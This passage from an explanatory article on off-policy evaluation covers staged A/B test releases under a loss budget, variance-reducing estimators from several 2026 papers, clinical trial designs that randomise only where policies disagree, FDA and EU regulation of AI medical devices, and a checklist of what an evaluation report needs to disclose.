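For example, suppose a team is willing to lose up to $10,000. Before testing, it expects no change in revenue per user, with a standard deviation of $0.50. The loss then has a 1% chance of exceeding about $1.16 per user, so the first stage can include about 8,600 users. If those users bring in the same revenue as the control group, with a standard error of 2 cents, the loss that has a 1% chance of being exceeded falls to less than 5 cents per user. The team could then increase the total to about 215,000 users. If the first users instead bring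 in $1.20 less each than the control group, the loss is already over $10,000 and the team stops the release.

This approach makes the trade-off explicit, because a larger budget gets good changes to users sooner. The calculation assumes that one user's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, which would be false if the two groups shared an advertising budget. A hospital would have to do more than measure losses in deaths instead of dollars to use this calculation.

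Treatment policies are later tried under supervision on a few patients and then tested in a randomised trial. Small studies like the 16-patient insulin trial in China can reveal practical problems and frequent harms, but not a modest change in mortality. To detect a fall in mortality from 20% to 18%, a trial would need about 6,200 patients in each arm.

### More precise A/B tests

The methods of off-policy evaluation can also shorten the live test itself. To reduce the noise from cases where the old and new policies agree, Jeunen treats both arms as a single log from a mixture of the two policies. If the arms are equal in size, each reward gets the weight

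$$w=\frac{\pi_1(a\mid x)-\pi_2(a\mid x)}{\tfrac12\big(\pi_1(a\mid x)+\pi_2(a\mid x)\big)}.$$

If both policies are deterministic, the weight is zero when they agree and 2 or −2 when they differ. Comparing two rankers that agree on 90% of requests then takes only about a tenth of the usual traffic, if outcomes are about equally noisy whether or not the rankers agree.

The gain can be even larger for policies that choose at random. On the website with two ads that have click rates of 5% and 8%, showing the better ad to 80% of visitors instead of 70% raises the overall click rate by 0.3 percentage points. With 10,000 impressions, an ordinary A/B test estimates this difference with a standard error of 0.52 points, compared with 0.05 points when using these weights and the best baseline.

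Jeunen proves that, with the best baseline, this estimator is at least as precise as the ordinary comparison, and more precise whenever the policies overlap and outcomes are noisy where they do. An equal split of traffic isn't always best. In one simulation, giving 81% of the traffic to the more exploratory policy reduced the variance by 18%. The method needs the exact probabilities of both policies, and Jeunen tested it only in simulations. The method in *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* also leaves the test unchanged, and allows for errors in estimated probabilities.

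*A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) derives nearly the same estimator by comparing each policy with an imaginary one between them. With arms of equal size, its formula is Jeunen's without the baseline. In tests simulated from KuaiRec video data, the estimator needed 100–200 records to reduce the chance of picking the worse policy to 5%, while the ordinary comparison needed 350–400.

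They also report that when two policies were similar, an ordinary A/B test picked the worse one in 27% of simulated trials, while an off-policy comparison using only arm A's data did so in 9%, because its two estimates shared most of their noise. This doesn't show that offline evaluation is safer than a live test in practice, because the simulation had exact propensities and full coverage, and users didn't change their behaviour after launch.

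Gupta and Maji (2026), in *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing*, go further and change which actions users see during the test. Instead of assigning users to arms, their system samples each action with probability

$$\pi_0^*(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\big|\pi_1(a\mid x)-\pi_2(a\mid x)\big|\,\sqrt{s(x,a)},$$

where $s(x,a)$ is the average squared error of a reward prediction made from earlier logs. The test therefore concentrates on actions where the policies differ and the reward is hard to predict. In simulations, the best version matched the accuracy of an ordinary A/B test with 39–51% of the traffic.

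That saving can leave users worse off, because the formula doesn't account for how good an action is. For the two ads, it would show the worse one to 44% of visitors, compared with 25% when traffic is split equally between the two policies. The test would need about 17% fewer impressions than Jeunen's method, but the click rate during it would fall by about 8%. Without separate arms, the test also can't measure how people respond to weeks of using one policy. Jeunen's method seems better for most teams, since it gets much of the benefit from an ordinary A/B test.

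Clinical trials could also exploit overlap, by randomising only the patients for whom a new rule and the doctors choose different treatments. Suppose a dosing rule differs from the doctors' choice in half of all patients, and lowers mortality in that half from 20% to 16%. A trial that randomises only those patients needs about 1,500 per arm, which means screening about 5,900. A trial that randomises everyone needs about 12,300 patients in total. Doctors would have to record their intended treatment before seeing the rule's advice, or the comparison would be unfair.

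### What medical regulators accept

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that recommends treatment. *Use of Real-World Evidence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Medical Devices* (2025) is the FDA's nonbinding guidance on when it can accept data from routine care as evidence. According to the FDA, such data can support approval of new devices and new uses for existing ones if they are relevant and reliable.

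Past records have sometimes been central to an approval, as when the FDA used retrospective medical records to approve TheraSphere, a liver cancer treatment, in 2021, according to Becaris Publishing. Those records came from patients who had received TheraSphere. Off-policy evaluation provides much less direct evidence because nobody in the records received treatment from the new policy.

FDA clearance doesn't prove that an AI device benefits patients, and many devices reach the US market with little evidence of how they affect patients' health. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials. Three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Most AI devices analyse medical images, so these figures don't show that the FDA would accept a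 drug-dosing policy on similar evidence.

A policy may also change after approval. Manufacturers can submit a plan for future updates and then make the covered changes without a new application each time (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). For devices based on generative AI, the FDA has asked for comments on a framework that considers how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be, according to *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). A system that orders drugs itself would rank higher for independence than one that advises a doctor. More guidance may follow, since *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027.

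In the European Union, independent organisations called notified bodies, rather than a central agency, assess all but the lowest-risk medical devices. Under the Medical Device Regulation as adopted in 2017, software that informs treatment decisions falls into the highest risk class if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm. A sepsis dosing policy would probably fall into that class. Devices in it normally need a clinical investigation, with exceptions such as equivalence to a device already on the market.

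The regulation defines clinical data as information from the use of a device. An off-policy estimate based on doctors' past decisions doesn't seem to meet that definition, because nobody had used the device. The estimate could still help to justify a clinical investigation and to choose which policy to investigate.

### What an evaluation report should disclose

The FDA guidance on routine-care data asks companies to submit a study protocol and an assessment of the data's relevance and reliability, according to IPN's *Final guidance on using Real-World Evidence (RWE)*. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance, includes an example of a model card, which summarises a model's purpose, performance and limits. A report on an off-policy evaluation needs more detail about how the old decisions became evidence for new ones:

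- **Decision:** the thresholds for rejecting, testing and deploying, the costs behind them, and whether the team set them before seeing the results.
- **Policies:** the exact versions compared, including any rules that can override them.
- **Reward:** its definition, the period it covers, any discounting, and how it relates to the outcome that people care about.
- **Records:** the dates and sites, the cases left out, the treatment of missing outcomes, and the length of any time steps.
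- **Propensities:** whether the system recorded them or analysts estimated them, and how well estimated ones matched actual choices in held-out data.
- **Coverage:** how often the new policy would take actions that the old one rarely or never took, and what the estimate assumes about them.
- **Estimator:** the method and all its settings, the share of weight lost to clipping, and the results of every other estimator the team tried.
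- **Weights:** their average, the largest one's share of the total, and the effective sample size, both overall and where the policies differ.
- **Uncertainty:** an interval for the uplift, and any sources of error it leaves out, such as fitted models held fixed.
- **Selection:** how many policies and settings the team compared, and whether the final estimate uses data that played no part in the choice.
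- **Baselines:** results for current practice, an imitation of it, and random choice.
- **Sensitivity:** how strong a hidden factor would have to be to reverse the conclusion, and whether other reasonable choices of reward or time step do so.
- **Track record:** how earlier estimates from the same method compared with live results, including the failures.
- **Next stage:** who will be exposed first, what result will stop the release, who has the authority to stop it, and which later decisions the team will audit.
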